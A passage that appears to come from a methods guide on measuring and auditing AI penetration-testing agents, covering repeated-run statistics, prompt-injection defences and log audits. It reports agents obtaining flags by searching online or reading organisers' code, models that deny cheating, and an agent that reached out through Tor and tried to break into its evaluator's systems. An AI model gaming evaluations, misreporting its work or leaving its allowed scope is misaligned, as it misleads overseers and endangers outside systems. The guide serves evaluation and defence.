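pass@k = 1 − C(m−c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They then average over the tasks. In the harder AutoPenBench task, four of ten runs succeeded. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. Twenty of these contain no success and four contain only successes, so pass@3 is 83% and pass^3 is 3%. Someone who reads only that the agent "scored 83%" could badly misjudge how dependable it is. Deng and colleagues' practice of reporting the best of three trials is a form of pass@3, and a fair comparison would give every other system three trials as well.

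The two measures can also distinguish agents with the same average success rate. Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, while another always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Both average 50%, but over five runs the first agent's pass@5 is 97% and its pass^5 is 3%, while the second agent scores 50% on both.

Real agents fall in between. In the more elaborate of the two harnesses, DeepSWE solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, 52.9% at least once in five runs and 15.5% in all five. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, the last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%, so some tasks must have been much easier for it than others. DeepSWE's gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 37.4 points, wider than the 24.9 points that the paper's introduction gives as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance. The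 24.9-point figure is Devstral-2's largest gain from one attempt to five.

### What a few runs can establish

An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five has an observed rate of 80%, but its true rate could be much lower or higher. A Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. Its limits are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

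| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0–43% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 38–96% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 57–100% |
| 4 of 10 | 40% | 17–69% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67–89% |

The simpler formula in many textbooks, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1−p̂)/n), works badly with so few runs. For four successes in five, its upper limit is 115%. For five out of five, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though the true success rate could be lower.

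The top row matters most for safety. An evaluator who sees no successes in five runs may want to conclude that a model can't carry out an attack, but the result is compatible with a success rate of up to 43%. The evaluator can also work out beforehand how many runs it would take to see a rare success. To have a 95% chance of seeing an event at least once, when each run produces it with probability p, the evaluator needs

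n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If runs are independent, a tester needs nine of them to have at least a 95% chance of finding a weakness that the agent finds in 30% of runs. The tester needs 36 if the agent finds it in 8% of runs, as with the kernel flaw that Heelan was looking for, and 299 if the agent finds it in 1%.

All these calculations assume independent runs. Five runs with the same seed on a deterministic server count as one, and repeated runs of the same task can't replace runs of different tasks. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks ten times each, always succeeds at five and always fails at the others. Treating this as 50 successes in 100 independent trials gives an interval of 40–60%. But an evaluator who wants to know how the agent would do on similar tasks has only ten independent results, which give an interval of 24–76%. More runs of the same ten tasks would not narrow it.

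### Comparing and merging reports

A penetration test produces a list of findings, so its runs need a different comparison. One option is the agreement measure that Noumi and colleagues use, which divides the number of findings two runs share by the number of distinct findings across both. With more than two runs, the tester can average this figure over all pairs.

Agreement between two runs tends to be lower than the share of weaknesses each run finds. If a run finds each of a target's weaknesses with probability p, independently of other runs, the expected agreement between two runs is roughly p/(2 − p). An agent that finds 80% of the weaknesses in each run will score only about 0.67, and one that finds 30% will score about 0.18. High agreement can also be misleading, because reporting the same false finding in both runs raises the score.

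Before calculating agreement, the tester must decide when two descriptions refer to the same weakness. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to match each reported finding to a list of known weaknesses. A matching algorithm then paired findings and weaknesses one to one, so an agent got no extra credit for reporting the same weakness twice. On 50 findings that human experts had already sorted, the method made about one mistake. Findings that match nothing on the list may still be real, so the paper recommends that experts review them periodically and add any they confirm to the list.

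A study written mostly by employees of the security company Ethiack tested two open-source penetration-testing systems, Strix and PentAGI, with four models each, along with Claude Code. Every combination attacked three deliberately vulnerable web applications three times, starting each time from a fresh copy. The applications contained 108 known weaknesses in total, and no combination found them all in a single run.

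For every combination, merging the three reports captured more weaknesses but also collected the errors from each report. Merging nearly doubled the share of known weaknesses found by Strix with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and most of its findings were still correct. PentAGI with the same model accumulated so many false findings that its merged report scored lower than its average single report on a measure that gives extra weight to accuracy. To see how this can happen, suppose each of three runs reports 20 real weaknesses and five false ones. If the real ones mostly overlap and the false ones don't, the merged report might contain 26 real findings and 15 false ones, and the share of correct findings would fall from 80% to 63%. Repetition therefore works best with a validator that removes false findings before the tester merges the reports.

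The same data can help a tester decide when to stop repeating runs. Suppose three runs together produce six findings that each appear in only one run. On average, each run has added two findings that the other two missed, and a fourth run will probably add slightly fewer. If every finding appears in at least two runs, another run of the same agent is unlikely to add much. There may still be weaknesses that this agent never finds, so the money may be better spent on a different model or a human tester.

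### Matching the measure to the purpose

| Purpose | What to report | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a client's weaknesses | Every validated finding from any run, with the number of runs that found it | Dropping a proven weakness because only one run found it |
| Checking for changes since the last test | How often the agent finds each known weakness, and the agreement between reports | Treating one missing finding as proof of a repair |
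| Measuring a model's abilities | The success rate on each task, with the number of runs and an interval | Publishing only the best run |

A client who wants to fix weaknesses needs the combined findings from all runs. How often the agent found a flaw doesn't affect whether the flaw exists, but it gives a rough idea of how soon a similar attacker would find it. This may help the client decide what to fix first.

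Stability matters more in a regular check after repairs. Suppose the agent finds a certain flaw in 80% of runs while it exists, and the client thinks the repair had an even chance of working. If one run misses the flaw, the probability that the repair worked rises from 50% to 83%. If three independent runs miss it, the probability rises to 99%. But for a known flaw, rerunning the proof script from the original finding is faster and more reliable than any number of agent runs, provided the client's changes haven't broken the script. Repeated runs are more useful for showing whether a new model or harness is worse than the old one at finding weaknesses in general.

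An evaluator measuring ability needs the success rate and its uncertainty, and may also want the cost per success. *When Success Rates Mislead*, from the security company Irregular, proposes dividing the total cost of all runs by the number that succeeded. If ten runs cost $20 each and two succeed, an attacker can expect to spend $100 per success. If the attack is worth thousands of dollars and the attacker risks nothing by failing, it is worth attempting despite the 20% success rate. The cost per success also needs an interval, because with only two successes it could easily have been half or twice as large.

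### Comparing two agents or two defences

To detect a difference between two agents, a tester needs enough runs to distinguish it from ordinary variation. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of δ points at the usual 5% significance threshold, each agent needs about

n = 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

runs of the whole benchmark, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With the median σ of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found, a difference of two points takes nine runs per agent and a difference of one point takes 36. With the 7.9 points of the 40-task example, even a difference of ten points takes ten runs.

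Few security evaluators can do this many runs, and three is common. Conde and colleagues suggest publishing an effect size, the difference in mean scores divided by the standard deviation, alongside the significance test. PentAGI with Sonnet did better than Strix with Sonnet on a combined score for accuracy and completeness. The p-value was 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the effect size was 2.17, which researchers conventionally call large. Conde and colleagues are right that a non-significant result from three runs doesn't prove that two systems are equal. But when both groups have the same number of runs, the effect size is the test statistic multiplied by a constant, so it adds no evidence beyond the test. Three runs per system are also too few to estimate the effect size precisely.

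More runs don't help if an irrelevant factor differs between the two conditions, or stays fixed at an unrepresentative value in both. In the benchmark that Bounite and Iklassov studied, the outcome of many cases depended on the hash seed, a number that Python draws when a program starts and that is unrelated to the model's seed. The harness stored the names of the agent's tools in an order that depended on this number, so the attacker's tool appeared first in some runs and last in others. For Llama-3.1-8B, changing the hash seed changed the outcome of up to 17% of the cases, but the overall attack success rate moved by at most five points because most of the changes cancelled out.

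With a fixed hash seed and a deterministic server, all 400 outcomes were identical on every re-run, which would have hidden the problem. Sorting the tools alphabetically would also have made runs agree, but the success rate would have been misleading because the attacker's tools all had names that sort before the others. The attacks succeeded in 48.2% of cases with the list sorted and 29.5% with it reversed. A similar effect could occur in a penetration test if the harness always lists the target machines in the same order and the agent spends most of its effort on the first few. The tester can shuffle such lists for each run and record the order in the manifest.

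Bounite and Iklassov used shuffled lists to test whether a defence worked. The defence repeats the user's task after every tool result to remind the agent what it should be doing. It lowered the attacks' success rate against Llama-3.1-8B by 4.5 points with one hash seed and by 1.8 with another, but two runs without any defence could differ by five points, so single runs could not separate the effect from noise. They then chose eight random orderings and compared the agent with and without the defence under each. The success rate was lower with the defence all eight times, by 4.8 points on average. If the defence had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to go either way, and all eight would agree in direction only 2 times in 2⁸, or 0.8% of the time. Correcting for a second agent they tested raises this to 1.6%.

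They also found that the scoring rules could produce apparent effects. In four runs, a formatting error made the server reject every request, and the benchmark reported that no attacks had succeeded, as if the agent had been perfectly secure. The remedy, as with refusals that score zero, is to mark such cases as inconclusive and report how many there were. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) warns that a test scenario can also run without any error message and still measure nothing.

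A real drop in successful attacks may also occur because the agent has stopped doing useful work. One defence, which wraps the task in a warning, stopped 110 attacks on Mistral-Nemo-12B, but in 76 of them the agent had not used any tools. When comparing penetration-testing agents for safety, the tester should therefore report how much authorised work each one did as well as how often it left the scope.

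If a model scores the runs, variation in its scoring adds to the variation between runs. Bounite and Iklassov gave seven models the same evidence in different orders and asked whether to allow an action. Six changed their decision on 17–91% of the 98 actions, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most stable, changed its decision on 7%. A tester can check for this by having the model score the same logs several times with the evidence shuffled, which costs much less than running the agent again.

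This work mostly uses one benchmark and open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters, and it studies attacks on agents rather than attacks by them. Effect sizes may differ elsewhere, but the same mistakes could occur in any harness. Bounite and Iklassov also cite *Attack success rate is not a number* (Pathade, Pawar and Patil, September 2026), which found that most papers on agent security report neither repeated runs nor variance, and that single runs can rank defences in the wrong order.

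Even precise success rates may not be comparable. *SoK* (2026), a review of 44 works on the security of multi-agent systems, found that 13 calculated an attack success rate but counted different things. If an attacker sends ten messages in each of ten runs and one message per run gets through, the success rate is 10% per message and 100% per run. The review recommends naming the unit and defining what counts as a success.

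### What repetition costs

Repeating runs on a laboratory copy mainly takes money and time. Bounite and Iklassov needed 0.5 to 2.4 GPU-hours for each run of their 400 cases, so eight matched pairs took 8 to 38 GPU-hours. Conde and colleagues suggest using past results to choose a smaller set of targets whose scores closely follow those of the full set, and occasionally returning to the full set. They also recommend running two systems at the same time when comparing them, because a hosted model may change from one week to the next.

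Live targets impose stricter limits. Parallel runs can interfere with each other, for instance if one agent changes a password that another is about to use. Sequential runs encounter a target that earlier runs have altered. Password guessing is especially risky. If a company locks accounts after five wrong guesses, two runs that each try three passwords per account could lock out the whole staff, although either run alone would have been harmless. The mediator therefore needs to limit guesses across all runs as well as within each one. It also needs a shared limit on requests per minute, since nine agents scanning at once put nine times the load on a server that customers are using.

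Repetition also makes detection more likely. If the defenders have a 20% chance of noticing each run, they have an 87% chance of noticing at least one of nine. They may then block the agent's address or repair the weakness, so the remaining runs no longer measure the same thing. In a covert exercise, it may be realistic to run the agent only once on the live system and do the repetitions on a copy. Repeated runs on the copy can show how much the agent varies, although the copy may lack weaknesses that exist only in the live system.

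A tester can reduce the load by scanning the network once and giving every run the same results. The runs are no longer fully independent, because any port the scan missed will be missing from all of them. One compromise for a client's test is to share the slow, noisy scans, let each run choose its own path from the results, and repeat the scans once near the end. The rules of engagement should state the number of runs, their timing and their combined limits, since permission for one test may not cover repeated runs.

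## Auditing finished runs from their logs

If the harness mislabels what happened in its runs, the success rate will be wrong however many times the runs are repeated. An auditor can find such mistakes by comparing the reported results with the stored requests, responses and commands, and with the harness's code. After writing a first draft of a 400-run study from May 2026, Erdem audited the logs, withdrew one of the main results, and released the logs and code along with the corrections.

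### Four models against one target

Erdem's target was a virtual machine with three deliberate weaknesses: a website open to SQL injection, a remote-login service (SSH) with an easily guessed password, and a file server that let anyone download a file of login details. Four models attacked it 100 times each, over about 60 hours in March 2026, and each run could last up to 25 steps. All used the same harness and the same prompt, which described an authorised test, named suitable tools and listed the phases of the attack in order. The model labelled each command with the current phase.

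| Model | Runs that exploited all three services | Distinct strategies | Average steps | How the other runs ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 | 16 | 8 gave up early, 7 ran out of steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 28 (not comparable) | 11 | Provider errors stopped 39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 | 24 | 23 ran out of steps, 21 declared the attack complete too soon |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 69 | 12 | 52 declared the attack complete too soon, 20 gave up early, 3 ran out of steps |

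A strategy here means the sequence of phase labels in a run. GPT-4o-mini's high strategy count partly reflects its longer runs. Gemini ended eight runs early because the target ignored pings. Nmap reported that the host seemed down, and the agent gave up without trying the option that skips the ping.

These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their success rates are weak evidence of how current agents perform. The recording mistakes found in the audit could happen with any model.

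### Provider errors recorded as refusals

The first draft gave Claude a refusal rate of 42%, because the harness had labelled 91 responses in 42 of its runs as refusals. The raw responses showed that all 91 were actually the same error message from Anthropic's overloaded servers. The timing also pointed to the servers, as the errors arrived after about half a second, while real answers took two to five seconds. In one run, Claude had carried out four steps of the attack under the same prompt before the error appeared on the fifth.

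The harness's code labeled every error from Anthropic as a refusal, except rate-limit errors, and ended the run if a "refusal" came after the second step. These errors cut short 39 runs. Erdem withdrew the 42% figure and now reports no refusals by any of the four models.

The correction should have gone further, because Claude's 61% success rate counts the 39 interrupted runs as failures. Erdem argues that the errors don't bias this rate because they had nothing to do with the model's behaviour, but counting the interrupted runs as failures lowers it. Claude exploited all three services in all 58 runs without an error, which gives a Wilson interval of 94–100%, compared with 77–91% for Gemini, so it may have been the most reliable of the four models. These 58 runs are a slightly favourable sample, because runs in which Claude struggled lasted longer and had more chances to hit an error, but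 they are a better guide to the model than the 61%.

A plot of success against time would have raised suspicion earlier. Claude exploited the SQL injection in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its last 50, while the other models showed no such decline. Without the error messages, an auditor might have concluded that Claude had become more cautious.

The claim of no refusals is also limited, because the harness answered any refusal in the first two steps with a reminder that the test was authorised, so the study measured only refusals that persisted after this reminder. Erdem also searched Claude's logs for phrases such as "I cannot", but a keyword search is weak evidence by itself. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) used one to look for refusals in logs from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. It caught a few cases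 but missed others, because models word their refusals in many ways. Erdem also inspected every run log manually, which is stronger evidence.

### Differences that the shared prompt concealed

Erdem intended to run every model at a temperature of 0.3. Comparing the harness's code with Anthropic's documentation showed that the harness never sent the setting to Claude, which therefore ran at the default of 1.0. Saved copies of the outgoing requests would have shown this directly. Erdem removed Claude from the comparison of strategies, leaving the counts of 98, 69 and 48 for the other three models.

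Erdem still describes Claude's 28 strategies as an upper limit on what it would have produced at temperature 0.3, since a higher temperature normally adds variety. However, overload errors made 32 of Claude's runs almost identical, which lowers the count. Because these two problems bias the count in opposite directions, 28 could be too high or too low.

The code also showed that the models received different amounts of history. The harness kept the prompt, the opening message and the last ten messages for the three hosted models, while Qwen, which ran locally, received the whole conversation. Qwen tried login details from the file server on the SSH service in 57 runs and GPT-4o-mini did so in 49, while Claude and Gemini never did. Erdem now accepts that the design can't separate ability from memory, so this difference, one of the study's more striking results, may not reflect ability, although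 it first seemed to.

The abstract still links this behaviour to the configurations that kept the most history. That can't be right, because GPT-4o-mini's history was as short as Claude's. The order of attack explains it better. Qwen and GPT-4o-mini usually started with the file server, so they already had the login details when they reached SSH. Claude and Gemini usually followed the order in the prompt, which puts the file server last. By then, they had often guessed the SSH password and no longer needed the file.

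sqlmap's stored results, which were kept outside the run logs, caused another problem. The harness never cleared them, so all but two of the 400 runs started with results from earlier runs. Qwen attacked the same copy of the target as Claude, and GPT-4o-mini the same copy as Gemini, so even the first Qwen and GPT-4o-mini runs could use what another model's runs had found.

Erdem estimates that the stored results saved 5–30 seconds at the step where sqlmap detects the injection, and concludes that they affected only timing. But Erdem also reports that the first successful exploit came within about 15–30 seconds, and for Claude and Gemini that exploit was usually the detection step. On a machine without stored results, it could take considerably longer, which would give defenders more time to react than the paper suggests. Some runs may also have been counted as successful because of an injection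 that sqlmap had stored from an earlier run, since a report from sqlmap was sufficient evidence of success.

Finally, the harness influenced the paths the agents took. It prompted the model to stop repeating itself when three replies in a row began with the same 200 characters, and to move on after three steps in the same exploitation phase. It also blocked about 14 dangerous commands. Erdem therefore treats the statistics on strategies and on movement between phases as properties of the model and harness together. The same model might explore a website for much longer without these interruptions.

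### How agents obtained their flags

Erdem's audit asked whether the harness had recorded the outcomes correctly. In capture-the-flag exercises, even a correctly recorded success can mislead, because an agent can submit the right flag without having broken into anything. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, traced the origin of each flag in four steps:

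1. They put all the actions in a run in time order, including those of any sub-agents.
2. A language model labelled each action with a phase of the attack and a technique.
3. A program found where the flag first appeared: in output from the target, in an outside source, or only in the agent's own reasoning.
4. A language model looked for the first action that really exploited the target. If that action came before the flag appeared in the target's output, the run counted as a genuine solve.

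The audit covered 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four benchmarks. The agents recovered 1,056 flags. An executed attack supported 72.9% of them. For another 10.9%, human reviewers confirmed that the agent had worked out the flag by reasoning, without a visible attack. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. Across benchmarks, this share ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench.

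Most of the unsupported flags don't indicate cheating. In 151 cases, the challenge was at fault because it exposed the flag, for instance in a file that the agent could read without breaking in. In 17 cases, the agent remembered the answer or looked it up. For example, a benchmark that checks only the flag would have credited an agent based on DeepSeek V4 Pro that couldn't download the program it was supposed to analyse, called the challenge "well-known" and wrote down the correct flag. It would also have credited an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 that couldn't reach its target and found the solution in the organisers' public code repository.

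When Milner and colleagues counted only executed attacks, every model's score fell by 17–23% and the ranking changed. That standard also rejects flags the agent legitimately worked out, for example by reasoning through a cipher. A fairer score would count those and exclude only unsupported flags.

Security researchers checked a tenth of the automatic labels without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the cases where the target had revealed the flag without an exploit. The second figure is imprecise because they checked only about 15 of the 151 such cases. A simpler method, which looked for suspicious keywords in the command that first revealed the flag, couldn't tell genuine solves from unsupported ones. It marked 28% of the genuine solves and 29% of the unsupported ones as suspicious. The command alone isn't enough, because an agent that prints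 the readable text in a program may be analyzing it carefully or may just stumble on an exposed flag.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 22 models run on 23 Cybench tasks with web search tools. When no instruction prohibited cheating, 78 of 210 successes (37%) involved cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks but solved only two without a shortcut. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had identified only four Cybench solutions that earlier models found online, three by GPT-5 and one by o3.

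Different definitions explain part of the gap. Kouremetis and colleagues counted as cheating any search that named the competition, even if it didn't find the answer, and their first set of runs had no rule against searching. When the prompt listed the forbidden actions and gave automatic failure as the penalty, 11 of 185 successes still involved cheating. Auditors who report a cheating rate therefore have to state what they counted, which tools the agent had and what the prompt prohibited.

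### Grading an agent's behaviour with a model

An agent can reach its goal through a real attack and still break the client's rules. In *PentestJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could check for such violations in the log. They divided broad requirements, such as respecting the scope, into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent left a certain machine alone. The model answered each question separately. It could search the log for particular commands and save notes, because some logs were too long to read at once.

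Thirteen models graded three runs of a GPT-4.1-based agent against the Game of Active Directory practice network, grading each run five times. The runs averaged 138 tool calls, and human experts provided the reference answers. The best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the experts on 85% of the questions. Its F1 score, which combines the share of a judge's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random answers. Grading a run with this model cost about $9, compared with roughly $95 for an expert paid $120 an hour.

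The average hides a serious weakness in judging operational security, such as whether the agent avoided unnecessary traces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 0.50 on these questions. GPT-4.1 scored 0.88, although the agent it was grading also ran on GPT-4.1. Vaguely worded requirements caused other errors. Some judges failed the agent for brute-forcing passwords when it had only cracked stolen password hashes offline, which the rules allowed. Making the requirements more specific fixed this. The study shows that the method can work, but it covered only three runs of one task, so it can't establish how accurate a judge would be on other tests.

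The human labels used to check a model judge are also uncertain. The experts in that study never disagreed, but the five professional testers in *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) did when they decided which of 4,897 tool calls violated the scope. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Individual testers averaged an F1 of 0.78 against the majority of the others, while the best model reached 0.66. *StealthBench* (2026) extends this kind of grading to how well an agent avoids detection. Because experts can disagree, a tester who relies on a model judge should have at least two people label a sample independently and publish how often they agreed.

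### Automated judges and manual reading

Model judges have trouble with long logs, especially when they must confirm that something never happened. In the PentestJudge experiment, the rules put an account called "vagrant" out of scope. Weaker judges looked at a handful of tool calls, didn't see the name and passed the agent with more than 100 calls still unread. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their judge overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, such as a search for flag files at step 200. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports the same pattern for coding agents. Its model judges agreed well with people on narrow checks, such as which files an agent had read, but struggled with instructions that required them to track every action.

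Text search handles the "vagrant" question better because it covers the whole log, but it can't interpret the matches. For example, a command that reads a flag file is legitimate as part of an exploit sent to the target, but it is cheating if the agent runs it on the harness's own machine. Kouremetis and colleagues therefore had a judge read all 1,518 transcripts and a program search them for suspicious patterns. The judge reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, and a person decided any that remained.

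This process accepted a transcript as clean when both the judge and the program found it clean, so it can still miss cheating that neither noticed. The person also needs to read a random sample of the apparently clean logs. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the monitor was a language model that its developers tested against examples they had found by hand. The institute treats the cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases.

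Getting the same verdict from a judge several times is no evidence that the verdict is right. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which used simulated customer-service tasks, a judge repeated its earlier verdicts 98.2% of the time but matched the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. The benchmark could be wrong in some of the cases where the two differed.

Human reviewers can understand an unusual attack, but they can't read thousands of logs, and CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour. If 10 of 1,000 logs contain a violation, a reviewer who reads 30 at random has a 26% chance of seeing at least one.

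Suppose an agent issued 10,000 commands, 100 of them out of scope. If a judge catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 2% of the in-scope commands, a person has 288 commands to read. About two thirds of the flags are false, and ten violations remain undetected. This greatly reduces the reading for someone estimating how often the agent left its scope, but missing ten violations is unacceptable for someone who must tell a client that none occurred.

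Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. An analysis meant to find rare, harmful actions should minimise missed cases, since a person can quickly dismiss false alarms.

Manual reading is most useful where mistakes are likely. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading runs that stopped near a limit, runs of tasks that gave different results on repeated attempts, and runs that succeeded in surprisingly few steps, which may have used a shortcut. They also recommend reading some transcripts in full and only the beginning and end of others, to cover more runs.

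Asking the agent what it did is a poor substitute for auditing its logs. AISI found that models didn't reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. The cheating often didn't appear in their written reasoning either, and some models considered whether an action was cheating and then took it anyway.

### An audit procedure

The order of the checks matters because an early mistake can invalidate later results. For example, an auditor who calculates success rates before looking for provider errors will have to recalculate the rates.

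1. Check that the record is complete. The auditor compares the number of logs with the number of runs that the harness started, using an independent record such as the provider's bill where possible. Erdem's software deleted runs in which every phase label was missing and tried again up to three times, so 400 logs may represent more than 400 attempts. The auditor also looks for gaps in the event numbers and checks the hash chain against the fingerprint that the client holds. If a model or program scored the runs, the log should include the evidence it received, its instructions and its decision. Numbering can cause false alarms. Erdem's harness counts steps from 0 and its logs from 1, with an extra entry at the end, so a run limited to 25 steps can end at number 26.

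2. Compare the settings. The auditor checks the run manifest against the requests that the harness sent, separately for each provider, including the temperature, the model version and the amount of history. The harness's code may treat providers differently or interrupt the agent under certain conditions. The auditor also reads at least one full prompt per configuration. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports removing an agent's results after log analysis showed that its prompt contained examples from the benchmark itself. Files left on the attacking machine belong in this step too.

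3. Separate errors from the agent's choices. For every label such as "refused", "failed" or "nothing found", the auditor reads the raw response behind it. Grouping the responses by their exact text and response time quickly reveals server errors, and plotting results against time reveals outages. Very short runs deserve attention. Kouremetis and colleagues excluded one model's batch after finding that 18 of its 23 runs ended within six messages. The auditor reports the number of excluded runs and the reason, and gives the success rate with and without them.

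4. Check the scope. A program extracts every address and account from the commands and tool outputs and compares them with the signed grant. People decide the unclear cases. The auditor then compares the log with network records from outside the harness, because a command may connect to an address that it doesn't contain. AISI discovered an incident in July 2026 when its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. In another case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. That also triggered a security alert.

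5. Establish how the agent succeeded. For each success, the auditor finds where the flag or other proof first appeared and which action produced it. If the answer came from a web search, the harness's files or the model's memory, the auditor counts it separately. In a client's test, the validators check whether each weakness exists, and the log shows whether the agent found it by permitted means. Failures need checking as well, because a faulty task can make a capable agent look weak. Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in an airline customer-service benchmark had led to an underestimate of nearly 50% in how often leading agents succeeded five times out of five.

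6. Compare each claim with the evidence. The auditor recalculates every figure in the report from the logs and checks that different sections agree. Erdem's discussion of limitations, for example, states that none of GPT-4o-mini's runs declared the attack complete, while the results count 28 that did. A claim that the agent found no weakness needs log entries showing that the test covered that part of the target and finished. When a claim fails, the corrected report should state both the old and the new version, because someone may already have acted on the old one.
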